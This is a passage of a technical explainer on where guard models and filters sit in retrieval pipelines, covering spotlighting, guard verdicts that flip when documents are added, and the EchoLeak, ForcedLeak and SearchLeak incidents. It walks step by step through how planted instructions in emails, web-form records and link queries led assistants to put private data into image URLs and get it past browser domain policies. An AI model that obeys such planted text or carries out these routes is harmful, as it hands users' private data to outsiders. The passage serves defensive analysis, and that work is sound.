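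Which message the bank puts the forum post in therefore affects what Microsoft's system checks. If the post is in the system message, with delimiters, the system can check it for planted instructions. But the harm categories don't cover the post, because it is outside the latest user message. An abusive post with no instructions in it could reach the model unchecked, although a filter on the answer might still catch any abuse the model repeated.

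Microsoft also tells developers to JSON-escape unvetted documents. JSON is a common data format in which some characters have special meanings, such as a quotation mark that ends a piece of text. Escaping replaces these characters with codes so that a program treats them as part of the document. A line break becomes \n, a quotation mark gets a backslash in front of it, and "São Paulo" can become "S\u00E3o Paulo". Microsoft says this ensures that its safety system can parse the document. Escaping also stops quotation marks inside a forum post from looking like the delimiter's own. This matters more than it would with Bedrock's tags, because Microsoft's delimiter has no random part.

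Microsoft has since reorganised these controls. For the current version of Foundry, it lists four points where a filter can run: the user's input, the agent's call to a tool, the tool's response and the final output. The two tool points are in preview and work only for agents. Microsoft defines user input as "The prompt sent to a model or agent", which is broader than the latest user message, and its overview doesn't repeat the older rule. A developer who depends on either reading should test it.

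An agent's guardrail also entirely replaces the underlying model's guardrail. In Microsoft's example, a company sets a violence filter on its model, then builds an agent whose guardrail checks for violence only in the user's input and the final output. Text from tools enters the agent without a violence check, though the developer may think the model's filter still applies.

Lakera, an AI security company, also chooses checks by message role. According to its guide *Screening Agent Conversations*, it treats system and developer messages as trusted and doesn't screen them, but its detectors can screen user messages, tool results and the model's own output. The detectors flag problems only in the most recent exchange, though some use earlier messages as context. For example, one detector compares a dangerous action with what the user asked for, which it can do only if the application sends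 the conversation so far.

Roles record only roughly where text came from. The separate set of Bedrock checks described in AWS's *Concepts* allows only the system, user and assistant roles. None of them fits a post that a stranger wrote and the application retrieved. If the bank submits the post as user text, the filter can check it, but the label attributes the stranger's words to Marta. If the post contains an instruction that Marta could legitimately give, the filter can't tell that it came from someone else.

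### Spotlighting

Labels can also help the main model. Hines and colleagues proposed spotlighting, which marks or encodes untrusted text before the application puts it in the template and adds an explanation to the system prompt. They described three versions:

- *Delimiting* puts a symbol at the beginning and end of the document. The system prompt tells the model not to obey anything between the symbols.
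- *Datamarking* repeats a symbol throughout the document, often in place of the spaces. The forum post would become "I^paid^€12^too,^for^a^transfer^to^Brazil."
- *Encoding* converts the whole document to a different representation, such as base64, which the model has to decode. "I paid" becomes "SSBwYWlk".

Hines and colleagues tested these versions of spotlighting on 1,000 artificial documents, each with a planted instruction to reply with a single keyword. Spotlighting reduced the attacks' success rate from over 50% to below 2%. Delimiting, the weakest version, only halved the rate for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Datamarking lowered it to about 3% when the same model summarized documents. Encoding lowered it to 0% for summaries and 1.8% for questions about a document.

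These results are now mainly of historical interest. The models date from 2023 or earlier, and the planted instruction was simple, which made success easy to measure. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) found that the low attack rates did not hold against attackers who adapt to the defence, and *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) confirmed this on a small model.

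Hines and colleagues anticipated part of the problem. They advised against delimiting, because an attacker who learns the symbols can include them in a document, and they recommended changing the datamarking symbol with each request for the same reason that AWS recommends a random suffix. They also compared language models to early telephone networks, which sent control signals and voices over the same line. Engineers moved the signals to different frequencies to prevent accidental interference, but people could still imitate the tones to make free calls. Sending the signals over a separate network was the lasting solution. In this comparison, spotlighting is like the change of frequency, and language models don't yet have an equivalent of the separate network.

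It isn't clear why spotlighting works. Hines and colleagues suspected that the marks make the boundary between trusted and untrusted text easier for the model to detect, but they said they didn't know. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) supports a different explanation. In that study of Google's models, the application inserted a marker after every eight characters of an email. The marker helped mainly by breaking up the planted instruction, which made the model less likely to recognise it. If this is generally true, spotlighting does less to show the model who wrote a passage than its designers intended. However, the study's markers split words, and datamarking between words may work differently.

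The order also matters with encoding, because a filter might run before or after it. A filter that runs after base64 encoding and doesn't decode the text would receive something like "SSBwYWlk" and could easily miss an attack that was obvious in the original. Base64 is reversible, so a filter could still recover the original text by decoding it.

Even much smaller format changes affect detectors. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested models on the same web pages in three text formats, all of which kept the planted instruction intact. Of the attacks that one model, GPT-OSS, detected in at least one format, it detected 18.49% in only one. A developer who encodes documents should therefore filter them before encoding, or give the filter the decoded text.

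Microsoft sells spotlighting as an option in Prompt Shields, its filters for prompt attacks. Microsoft doesn't document whether the filters scan text before or after spotlighting encodes it. In the announcement, Microsoft wrote that the service transforms untrusted content before the model receives it and can detect malicious instructions. The sample result quotes a planted sentence in plain English, which suggests that the scan uses the original text or a decoded copy. A developer can check by sending the same harmless test document with spotlighting on and off and comparing the results.

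The option is off by default and has some drawbacks. According to Microsoft, the model sometimes mentions the encoding in its answer unasked. Base64 also makes text about a third longer, which raises the price of each request and can push a large document over the input limit. The added length can affect filters too. A filter that accepts less text than the model may have to check a long prompt in pieces, while the model processes it whole.

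## Checking retrieved text: too early to see it, or too crowded to judge it

A filter that runs before retrieval can check Marta's question but not the fee schedule or the forum post. A filter that runs on the assembled prompt receives all three texts, but guard models make more mistakes when they have to judge one short question surrounded by other material.

### Where NeMo Guardrails checks documents

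NeMo Guardrails is a software library from the chipmaker NVIDIA for adding filters to AI applications. It calls the filters rails. According to NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview*, there are five kinds, which run in this order:

1. *Input rails* check the user's message and can allow, change or reject it.
2. *Retrieval rails* check the passages that a search has returned, and can drop or rewrite them before they enter the prompt.
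3. *Dialog rails* guide the conversation, for example by deciding whether the assistant should answer or use a tool.
4. *Execution rails* check the tools' inputs and outputs.
5. *Output rails* check the answer before the user receives it.

The diagram in NVIDIA's *Guardrails Sequence Diagrams* puts retrieval inside the dialog stage instead of before it, but retrieval comes after the input rails in both cases. If the bank sets up only input and output rails, the input rail correctly approves Marta's question, and the forum post then enters the prompt unchecked. The output rail may still catch a bad answer.

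This assumes that NeMo does the retrieval. The bank's own code might instead fetch the documents, fill in the template and send the result to NeMo as a user message. The same input rail would then receive the whole assembled prompt and act as a late check, so a developer can't tell from a filter's name what text it will receive.

### Scanning at ingestion, at retrieval or after assembly

The bank can check a document when adding it to its searchable collection (a step engineers call ingestion), when a search returns it, or after the template has combined everything.

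| When the filter runs | What it receives | What can change afterwards | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ingestion | One document, often in its original format, with no question | The document, the question it will answer, and the filter itself | One check for each new or edited document, with no wait for the customer |
| Retrieval | The passages found for one question, and the question if the developer supplies it | The text around the passages | A check on every question, while the customer waits |
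| After assembly | Everything the model is about to receive | Anything a tool returns later | A check on a longer text for every question, and more mistakes about the question itself |

Ingestion is a good time to look for hidden text. *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (2026), a set of tests for planted instructions, includes an optional cleaning step then. The step neutralizes text that a web page keeps off the screen, removes invisible characters and replaces lookalike ones. The cleaning has to happen before the application converts the page to plain text, because plain text doesn't record which sentences a browser would have displayed.

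But a document may change after the scan, so the bank has to repeat the scan after every edit, which can be a lot of work. *PULSAR* (2026) describes a document search system for businesses that processed 50,368 changed pages in a week, including 5,491 in the busiest hour. Half of the changes were searchable within about two seconds. If a safety check took 1.5 seconds per page, one filter would need 2.3 hours to check the pages from that busiest hour. The bank would have to run several filters at once or keep new pages out of the search until it had checked them.

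The filter may change too. *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* explains that AWS periodically updates the models behind its filters, partly to cover new kinds of attack. A forum post that passed an older version stays in the collection even if the current version would flag it, unless the bank rescans the collection.

A check at retrieval always uses the current filter and the current passage. *SearchInject* (2026) proposes a check for web search that scores the top 100 candidate pages before the application builds the prompt, drops those it rejects and keeps the rest in their original order. The main test measured whether planted pages got into the prompt, not whether the model then obeyed them. It also didn't adapt the pages to the defence, as a real attacker might.

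Unlike an ingestion scan, a filter at this stage can also receive the question. In *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines*, Rai (2026) trained a small language model to process the question and the retrieved text together. One AI model generated 5,233 labelled examples, and a second relabelled them without access to the first one's labels. Rai kept the 95% on which the labels agreed. On 659 test examples, the detector found 99.4% of the planted attacks and wrongly flagged 2.6% of the harmless texts.

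Rai also tested other companies' detectors, which received the retrieved text without the question. ProtectAI's detector found 88.8% of the attacks. Meta's Prompt Guard found 90.0% but also flagged 69.0% of the harmless texts, many of which were ordinary instructions. Much of the new detector's advantage probably comes from its training, since the test examples came from the same source as the training examples. The same small model found only 11.6% of the attacks before training. The trained model found none when given only the question. Including the question with the retrieved text mainly reduced false alarms.

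Rai's detector looks for instructions that don't fit the question, so it misses false claims. It found almost none of the attacks in PoisonedRAG, a test set whose planted documents contain false statements in fluent prose. If the forum post falsely claims that the bank has dropped a fee, the detector has no instruction to find. The check also took about 0.3 to 0.4 seconds per request, longer than Rai's target of 0.1 seconds.

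A filter that runs after the prompt is assembled can receive the same text as the model. For example, the program agentgateway passes requests from applications to models and can send them to a Bedrock guardrail on the way. According to agentgateway's *bedrock guardrails*, the guardrail receives the system prompt, the messages and the tool results by default. It receives the arguments of tool calls (the values the model passes to a tool) only if the developer changes a setting.

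### What Bedrock and Microsoft check

The "input" that vendors say their filters check depends on where the developer attaches the filter. AWS's *Use cases for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* lists four options: a direct call to a model, an agent, a knowledge base, and a step in a flow (a sequence the developer lays out in advance).

In a direct call, the input is whatever prompt the application sends, including the forum post unless tags exclude it. AWS charges for the model if the guardrail blocks the answer, but not if it blocks the prompt.

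An agent's guardrail covers less. According to HKU SPACE's *Securing Amazon Bedrock Agents*, a copy of an AWS blog post, the guardrail checks the user's input and the agent's final answer but not what goes into or comes out of the tools. If the bank's agent fetches the forum post with a search tool, the post reaches the model unchecked. AWS has since added guardrails at the gateway through which an agent calls its tools, according to its June 2026 announcement *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy*. They can check the inputs and outputs of those calls outside the agent's own code, so the agent can't bypass them.

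Bedrock Knowledge Bases is AWS's ready-made retrieval service. AWS's *Configure and customize queries for managed knowledge bases* lists the guardrail among the answer-generation settings for RetrieveAndGenerate, an operation that searches and answers in one call. The guide gives no guardrail setting for Retrieve, which only returns the passages. It also doesn't specify whether a guardrail on RetrieveAndGenerate checks the retrieved passages or just the question and the answer. AWS's guides to how guardrails work and where to attach them don't specify this either.

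A developer can check this with a harmless test. The bank could add a document containing an invented word to a test collection, set the guardrail to block that word in inputs but not in outputs, and ask a question that retrieves the document but doesn't contain the word. If the guardrail blocks the request, it has checked the passage.

The bank could also avoid the uncertainty by calling Retrieve and checking the passages itself before calling the model. AWS's ApplyGuardrail operation checks any text a developer sends it. AWS's *Extend Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to Tool Interactions Using the Strands Agents SDK* uses this operation to check text before the agent starts, before each tool call and after each tool returns a result.

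AWS says the check before the agent starts covers retrieved data, but its sample code checks only the text of the latest user message. That includes retrieved documents only if the application has already put them in the message. The code also submits tool results as outputs, so the guardrail applies its output rules to them. A protection that the developer has switched on only for inputs wouldn't run on a web page that the agent had just fetched.

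Microsoft's filters check the user's input for attacks by users, and check both the user's input and tool responses for indirect prompt injection. Which check the bank needs therefore depends on how the forum post reaches the model. It needs the check on user input if its own code adds the post to the prompt, and the check on tool responses if an agent fetches the post with a tool. Microsoft advises developers whose filters miss an expected attack to see whether they have turned on the right one.

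### What a check on one tool call knows

Checking every tool call covers more text, but each check may have access to very little of the conversation. *Securing AI agents*, a blog post by Matsuzaki from the software company Datadog, examines agents for which AWS runs the main loop. The developer can add a check to the code that carries out a tool call. This code receives the tool group's name, the operation's path and the arguments for that one call. It doesn't receive the user's request, the model's earlier messages or the results of other calls, so the check can't determine whether the call makes sense.

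Matsuzaki demonstrated the difference with a staged attack. A user asked an agent to summarize a bug report containing a planted instruction to fetch a dummy password with another tool. On the AWS agent, a check on the second tool's output detected the password. By then the model had followed the planted instruction, but the check could still have kept the password out of the answer if Matsuzaki had not switched off blocking to see how far the attack would go.

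Matsuzaki then ran the attack on an agent whose loop the developer controlled, with Datadog's own filter at six points. Each check received the conversation so far.

| Text that the filter checked | Verdict | Added delay |
|---|---|---|
| User's request | Safe | 1.83 s |
| Call to fetch the report | Safe | 1.88 s |
| The report | Unsafe | 1.46 s |
| Call to fetch the password | Unsafe | 2.16 s |
| The password | Unsafe | 1.56 s |
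| Final answer | Unsafe | 1.55 s |

The filter correctly approved the user's request, since the user had done nothing wrong. Given the conversation, the filter could also flag the call for the password before the tool ran. The six checks added more than ten seconds in total. This was one attack in a vendor's demonstration of its own product, so it shows what the filter can do at each position but not how often it succeeds.

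*When Context Flips, Safety Breaks* (Choi and Kwon, 2026) tested the value of context on 24 invented cases. In one, a program on a file server is writing an unusual amount of data. Normally it is sensible for the agent to wait for an engineer to review it. But if a monitor shows that the program is encrypting thousands of files, waiting is disastrous and the agent should stop the program at once. A filter that receives only the proposed action, "wait for review", gets the same input in both situations.

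Choi and Kwon gave the 24 harmful actions, without describing the situation, to a list of patterns, Llama Guard 4, and a language model with a fixed policy. None of these filters caught any of them. Each did catch at least three of six openly destructive actions, so the filters weren't simply broken. A language model that also received the state of the system caught all 24 harmful actions and allowed all 24 correct ones. Choi and Kwon treat this as an upper limit, because the description contained exactly the fact that made the action harmful. In a real system, someone would first have to know which facts to supply.

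### Harmless documents change guard models' verdicts

These results favour giving the filter more text. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* measured the disadvantage. The researchers compared guard models' verdicts with and without retrieved documents:

1. They collected 6,795 harmful requests from seven public test sets.
2. For each request, they retrieved five passages from English Wikipedia with BM25, a standard search method that ranks passages mainly by the words they share with the query.
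3. They put the passages and the request into a template, with the request at the end.
4. Five guard models judged each request by itself and again inside the filled template.
5. Eight language models answered the templated requests, producing 54,179 answers. The guards judged each answer twice, once alongside the original request and once alongside the templated one.

The guards were Llama Guard 2, 3 and 4 and two of OpenAI's open models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. The OpenAI models weren't built as guards, so the researchers prompted them to act as guards. Five passages is realistic because AWS's knowledge bases return up to five by default.

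Wikipedia passages don't make a harmful request harmless, so a reliable guard would give the same verdict both times. A flip is a case where it doesn't, and

flip rate = number of flips / number of cases judged

The researchers could calculate the flip rate without knowing the correct verdicts, so they didn't have to label 54,179 answers. But the flip rate counts corrections as well as new mistakes, so they also measured how many flips went from right to wrong.

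| What the guards judged | Average flip rate | Share of flips from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 10.9% | 72% |
| Answers to harmful requests | 8.4% | 64%, from 150 flips labelled by hand |
| Harmless requests | about 14% | 33% |

The five guards changed their verdicts on 3% to 24% of harmful requests. Llama Guard 4 had the highest rate, and about 90% of its changes were from right to wrong. Out of 1,000 harmful requests, it would miss about 216 that it had caught before and catch about 24 that it had missed, for a net increase of about 192 misses. Across all five guards, the share of harmful requests missed rose by an average of 7.3 percentage points.

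A guard that rarely flips on requests may flip often on answers. gpt-oss-20b had the second-lowest flip rate on requests but the highest on answers, at about 15%. Llama Guard 4 had the lowest flip rate on answers of the three Llama Guards. Among the hand-labelled answers, only a third of Llama Guard 3's flips were from right to wrong, compared with 80% of Llama Guard 4's, though these figures are rough because they are based on 30 flips per guard.

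One reason for the flips seems to be that Wikipedia passages push guards towards the verdict "safe", which corrects mistakes on harmless requests but causes them on harmful ones. In a test on 1,569 requests that sound dangerous but aren't, most of the flips were corrections. The researchers suggest that guards may associate informative text with safety, or may choose "safe" when the input is complicated. These explanations fit the verdicts on answers less well, since 46.5% of the 200 flips that the researchers labelled by hand (150 on answers to harmful requests and 50 on answers to harmless ones) went from safe to unsafe.

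A single passage caused many of the flips, and going from one to ten raised the flip rate only slightly for most guards. But the extra passages could change the direction of the flips. For Llama Guard 4, the share of request flips that went from a right verdict to a wrong one rose from 55.1% with one passage to 94.7% with ten, a change that a bank tracking only the flip rate would miss.

The researchers also replaced the relevant passages with random ones. On requests, this lowered the flip rate for three guards and raised it for the other two. On answers, it lowered the rate by 1.4 to 2.6 percentage points for every guard except gpt-oss-120b. Relevant text may be more distracting because it is harder to separate from the question, but the effect was small. Switching to Contriever, a search method that compares meanings instead of words, lowered most of the flip rates but did not eliminate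 the problem.

Two simple remedies did little. More reasoning lowered gpt-oss-120b's flip rate by about 0.5 percentage points on requests and 1.5 on answers. The smaller gpt-oss-20b ran out of tokens before reaching a verdict in about 20% of cases. New prompts that told the guards to ignore retrieved documents lowered the flip rate for all five guards on answers and for three on requests. On requests, however, a larger share of the remaining flips changed a correct verdict to a wrong one for four of the five guards.

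Some of the flips may have little to do with retrieval. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) tested guards on paraphrased texts. The larger Llama Guard 3 had a flip rate of 83% on texts where it had been unsure and 50% on texts it had confidently called unsafe, but only 0.25% on those it had confidently called safe. A verdict that flips when a text is reworded might also flip when an application adds a Wikipedia passage. The retrieval experiment did not measure the guards' confidence, so it can't separate these flips from ones specific to retrieval.

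The experiment also used only one collection of documents and five guards, all from 2025 or earlier. Its most important limit is that all the documents were harmless, so it could measure what a late filter loses but not how well it catches harmful documents, which is why the filter is useful.

### Longer prompts and newer guards

In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) tested 15 guards, some of them newer, on a related problem. They hid a harmful request or answer in harmless Wikipedia text and varied the total length from 256 to 32,768 words. The guards detected an average of 76.0% of the harmful texts at the shortest length and 25.1% at the longest.

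Detection fell mainly because of dilution, meaning that the harmful part made up a smaller share of the whole, and only partly because of length itself. When Chen and colleagues filled the space with copies of the harmful text instead of Wikipedia, detection fell much less, from 85.4% to 67.5%. They also measured the guards' attention, the weights a language model assigns to different parts of its input. As the harmless text grew, the weight on the harmful part fell by a factor of three to five in the six models they examined. When they hid only the harmless text from these guards, detection on long inputs rose from 47.8% to 70.2%.

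This seems to conflict with the finding that extra passages caused few extra flips. One explanation is length, since ten Wikipedia passages may total only a couple of thousand words. Position may also matter, because the request always came last in the retrieval experiment. Chen and colleagues found that guards detect harmful text better at the beginning or end than in the middle, and that this difference grows to about 31 percentage points for requests in texts of 16,384 words. Placing the request last may therefore have prevented the worst effects of dilution. An instruction planted in the third of five documents would fall in the middle, where guards detect harmful text less well.

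The two studies also found different effects of relevance, though both effects were small. Chen and colleagues found that guards detected more harmful text when the surrounding material was on the same topic, and suggest that a related topic makes the guard more sensitive to harmful text. In the retrieval experiment, relevant passages usually caused more flips. The two measurements aren't equivalent, because a flip can be a correction.

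Detection fell much less for some guards than for others as texts got longer. gpt-oss-safeguard, the OpenAI guard that reads a written policy, detected 83.7% of harmful texts at 256 words, 81.3% at 4,096 and 68.9% at 32,768. Llama Guard 4's detection rate fell from 55.5% to 9.1% by 4,096 words. A bank that filters long prompts can therefore avoid much of the loss by choosing the right guard, but it has to test the candidates on prompts as long as its own.

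Splitting the prompt also helps. Chen and colleagues cut the text into pieces, had the guard check each one, and blocked the whole text if the guard flagged any piece. For the longest texts, using 256-word pieces raised the average score of six guards from 40 to 78 out of 100. The score combines how many harmful texts a guard catches with how many of its alarms are correct. Splitting did not help with texts that were only 256 words long.

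Splitting a text into pieces requires many more checks, and each check could raise a false alarm. A text of 32,768 words makes 128 pieces. If a guard wrongly flagged 1% of harmless pieces, independently of one another, it would block 72% of harmless texts of this length. The main test probably understates this risk, because Chen and colleagues first removed every Wikipedia passage that any of a group of guards flagged as unsafe. A bank's leaflets and forum posts would not have been filtered this way.

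Splitting also narrows the filter's view again. A guard that receives 256 words from the middle of a forum post may have neither Marta's question nor the start of the post. If an instruction is harmful only in combination with the question, a guard without the question can't tell that it is harmful, just as an ingestion scan can't.

### Whether to move the filter after retrieval

The usual argument for moving a filter from before retrieval to after it has three premises:

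1. A filter before retrieval can't check the documents.
2. A filter after retrieval can.
3. The extra text doesn't make the filter worse at judging the user's message.

If all three were true, the later position would be at least as good for every request, apart from the delay.

By definition, a filter that runs before retrieval can't check the retrieved documents. In Matsuzaki's demonstration, the user's request contained nothing for the check to find. Whether a later filter can check the documents depends on the product and its settings. By default, agentgateway sends tool results to the filter, but a guardrail on a Bedrock agent doesn't receive them. A developer's tags can also exclude documents from a filter that runs after retrieval.

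The claim that extra text does no harm is false for the guards in both experiments. Even so, moving the filter may be worthwhile. Suppose that the bank receives M harmful messages and D harmful documents. Let δ be the increase in the share of harmful messages that the filter misses after the move, and r the share of harmful documents that it catches. If each request contains at most one of these harms, the move reduces the total number of misses when

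D × r > M × δ

In the earlier bank example, 8 of the 1,000 requests had a harmful message and 12 had a harmful document. For Llama Guard 4, δ was about 0.19, so moving the filter would make the bank miss about 1.5 more harmful messages. The move would be worthwhile if the filter then caught at least 2 of the 12 harmful documents. But if 18 requests had a harmful message and only 2 had a harmful document, the bank would miss about 3.5 more messages and catch at most 2 documents, so it should leave the filter where it is.

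Neither experiment measured r for a guard on an assembled prompt that contained planted instructions. Guards that look for harmful content may also be poorly suited to finding such instructions. In Rai's test, a small version of Llama Guard 3 found 43.7% of the attacks in the retrieved text, about half as many as ProtectAI's specialised detector. The inequality also leaves out false alarms, which the move may raise or lower. Wikipedia passages reduced false alarms on harmless requests, but a document full of ordinary instructions could increase them.

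The bank could use both positions, keeping the early filter on Marta's message and adding a separate check on the documents. The early filter would still judge the message by itself, so the documents couldn't cause it to miss a harmful one. The wait would be longer, and there would be more false alarms because either filter could block a request. If the early filter wrongly blocked 5% of harmless requests and the document check 2.6%, the two together could block up to 7.6%.

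The best evidence would come from running the same filters at each position on the same requests. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) provides tests that researchers could use for this, but its first results cover only the built-in safeguards of five open models, without any filters. One of them, Qwen-2.5-7B, gave more harmful responses when it received on-topic documents that didn't contain the answer than when it received none. Harmless documents can therefore weaken the main model as well as the guard, and a bank that tests its assistant without retrieval may overestimate how well both work.

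## Prompt-injection incidents traced stage by stage

In 2025 and 2026, security companies disclosed three attacks on workplace assistants: EchoLeak and SearchLeak on Microsoft 365 Copilot, and ForcedLeak on Salesforce's Agentforce. In each case, researchers showed that an outsider could make the assistant look up private data and send it to the outsider's server. Microsoft and Salesforce have fixed the flaws, and none of the researchers reported that customer data had been stolen.

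All three attacks used a stage that comes after the last filter in the bank's pipeline: the browser that displays the answer.

### How displaying an answer can send data out

An output filter checks an answer as text before the user's browser turns it into a page. If the text contains the address of an image, the browser requests the image automatically, and the server receives the whole address, including any extra text in it. An attacker who got the bank's assistant to put Marta's account number into the address of an image on the attacker's server would receive the number as soon as her browser displayed the answer. A link can carry data in the same way, but Marta would have to click it.

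Companies commonly use two defences. The application can remove outside links and images from the answer before the user receives it. The page can also have a content security policy, which includes a list of domains from which the browser may load images. The policies in these three incidents approved images by domain, so the browser would load an image from an approved domain regardless of the rest of the address or what the server did with the request.

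### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions using a worker's emails, files and Teams chats. In January 2025, the AI security company Aim Security found EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Copilot that could expose this data. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) explains that the attack began with an email from outside the company. When the worker later asked Copilot a question, retrieval could add the email to the prompt alongside internal documents, and the model then followed the instructions in the email. The attack was "zero-click" because the worker didn't have to open the email or click anything, but it still depended on the worker asking a question that retrieved the email.

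Three defences could have stopped the attack, and each failed for a different reason.

The first was a classifier that checks text for indirect prompt injection before it reaches the model. It let the email through because the email read like ordinary business correspondence. Ravia considers such emails hard but not impossible to detect, and points out that this one told its reader to use information from outside the email, which is a warning sign. The classifier therefore made an error even though its input contained evidence of the attack.

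The second defence removed outside links and images from Copilot's answer. It received the complete answer, but a link can be written in several ways, and the program that displayed the answer recognised more of them than the filter did. The filter treated the attacker's address as plain text, and a later stage turned it into a working image. This is the same mistake as checking a file path before converting it to standard form. It is easier to fix than most problems with language because a link has a standard form, the address it leads to.

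The third defence was the browser's policy, which blocked images from unknown domains. The researchers therefore looked for an approved domain that would pass a request on, and found a Microsoft Teams service that fetched outside addresses for anyone. This was a true blind spot because the policy checked only the domain, which was the same for a harmless request to that service and for one carrying stolen data.

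Microsoft took five months to fix the flaw. It attempted a repair in April but found further problems in May (Goldman, 2025, *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*). Microsoft told Goldman that it had fixed the issue "before our customers were impacted", that customers did not need to act, and that it was adding further layers of defence, but it gave no technical details. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study based on public information, says that Copilot now strips some links and images from outside emails, and that Microsoft reportedly added options to keep outside messages out of certain answers. If so, the repair changed both the text that reaches the model and the private data that can appear beside it.

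### ForcedLeak

Agentforce is Salesforce's platform for building AI agents that work with a company's customer records. Many companies that use Salesforce have a website form where potential customers, or leads, can leave their details, and Salesforce stores each submission as a record. Noma Labs, the research team of an AI security company, discovered that an attacker could hide instructions in a submission. *ForcedLeak* (Nytro, 2025) is a repost of Noma's full report.

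The instructions stayed in the database until an employee asked an agent to deal with that lead. The agent then read the record and followed the attacker's instructions as well as the employee's. In Noma's demonstration, the agent looked up other leads' email addresses and put them in the URL of an image.

A filter on the employee's request would have found nothing wrong, since the request was ordinary office work. The hostile text arrived later, when the agent fetched the record. This is the first cause of blind spots, text that arrives after the check. Noma's report doesn't identify any injection filter at that step or on the form, and mentions only inadequate cleaning of the text that visitors submit. So nobody outside Salesforce can say whether a classifier made a mistake or whether there wasn't one in the right place.

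The browser's policy had a list of approved domains, but one of them had expired, and Noma bought it for $5. The policy did not record who owned each domain, so the sale did not change how it handled the request. A change outside the pipeline had made an old approval wrong, much as an author can edit a forum post after the bank has checked it. A better classifier would not have corrected the list, but someone who regularly checked domain ownership could have.

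Noma reported the flaw on July 28, 2025, and published its findings on September 25. In between, Salesforce regained the domain. TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI* reports that from September 8 Salesforce also blocked any link from an agent to a domain that the customer's administrator hadn't approved. A Salesforce spokesperson told the news site Salesforce Ben that the company knew of Noma's report and had released patches to stop agents' output from going to untrusted addresses.

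The repair replaced a neglected list of domains with a stricter control, but that control is still a list, and administrators have to maintain it. PromptArmor, a security vendor, advises them not to approve whole groups of addresses where strangers can publish content, and to block images from any domain that doesn't need to supply them.

### SearchLeak

Microsoft had another such flaw a year after EchoLeak. *SearchLeak* (2026), by the security company Varonis, describes an attack on the enterprise search page of Microsoft 365 Copilot, which searches a worker's emails, calendar and files. Varonis published it on June 15, 2026, eleven days after Microsoft's advisory.

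This time the hostile text was in a link. Web addresses often include a search query so that people can share searches. Copilot's search page took the query from the address and immediately ran it as an instruction to the model. A worker who clicked an attacker's link therefore sent Copilot the attacker's instructions without typing anything. The link led to a genuine Microsoft site, so companies' filters for suspicious links were unlikely to block it.

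The attack combined features of direct and indirect prompt injection. The instructions came from a third party, as in indirect injection, but Copilot received them as if they were the user's own message. A model that had learned to obey users and ignore instructions in documents could still have followed them. The page could detect that the query came from a link, but it handled the query as if the worker had typed it. The record of who wrote the query was therefore lost, an example of the second cause, information that disappears before a check. An input filter could still have looked for a request to put an email's title into an image address, since few workers would type one, but Varonis doesn't identify any such filter.

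Copilot then searched the worker's mailbox with the worker's own permissions. In the demonstration, it took the title of an email. This matters because the titles of automatic emails often contain login codes.

Microsoft's defence against images in answers was a sanitizer that wrapped the answer so that the browser would display any code in it as plain text instead of acting on it. But the sanitizer ran only once the answer was complete. The browser displayed the answer piece by piece as the model wrote it, so it had already requested the image by the time the sanitizer ran.

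The sanitizer received all the text it needed and did its job correctly, but it ran too late to prevent this failure. Neither classifier error nor any of the three causes of blind spots accounts for it.

The request still had to get past the browser's policy. The policy approved Bing, Microsoft's search engine, and one of Bing's services fetched outside images for anyone who supplied an address. The policy did not cover that second fetch, which was the same gap as in EchoLeak. The list of approved domains that Ravia published in 2025 already included Bing's, so anyone who read about the earlier attack could have seen the route Varonis used.

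Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), its advisory on SearchLeak, states that the company has fully mitigated the flaw and that customers don't need to act. It doesn't specify which weaknesses Microsoft repaired. It classifies the flaw as command injection and doesn't mention the late sanitizer, so an engineer who searched vulnerability records for mistakes in the order of checks would not find SearchLeak.

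### The three pipelines side by side

| Incident | Where the hostile text entered | Filters and what each received | What brought the text and private data together | How data could leave | What the repair changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | An email from outside the company | Injection classifier: the email. Link removal: the complete answer. Browser policy: the image's domain | Retrieval, after the worker asked a question | An image request through a Teams service | No official details. Reportedly, Copilot strips some links and images from outside emails and can exclude outside messages |
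| ForcedLeak | A public web form | No documented filter on the form. Browser policy: the image's domain | The agent's search of customer records, after an employee asked about the lead | An image request to an expired domain that Noma had bought | Salesforce regained the domain and blocked agents' links to unapproved domains |
| SearchLeak | The search query in a link | No documented filter on the query. Sanitizer: the complete answer, after the browser had displayed it. Browser policy: the image's domain | Copilot's search of the worker's mailbox | An image request through a Bing service | No details |

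The browser's policy is the only defence that appears in all three rows, and all three attacks got past it through an approved domain.

### Demonstrated exposure and known theft

Aim demonstrated that EchoLeak worked on the real product. Aim's chief technology officer told Cybersecurity Dive that there was no evidence that anyone had targeted customers, although Reddy and Gujral's description of EchoLeak as the first real-world exploit of its kind could give the impression that criminals used it. Three days after the disclosure, the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded "none" under exploitation in an assessment included in EchoLeak's entry in GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database. In its advisory on SearchLeak, Microsoft likewise answered "No" to whether anyone had exploited the flaw.

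The evidence on ForcedLeak is thinner. Noma's report describes a demonstration but no thefts. However, Noma advises companies to search their existing leads for suspicious instructions, which suggests it could not rule out earlier attacks. Salesforce's *Security Advisories* list, which runs to October 2025, has no entry for the flaw.

Outsiders can't easily check any of these statements. Copilot and Agentforce run on their makers' servers, so Microsoft and Salesforce hold most of the records that would show an attack. The absence of known victims is still evidence, but it is weaker than it would be for software that thousands of companies run and monitor themselves.

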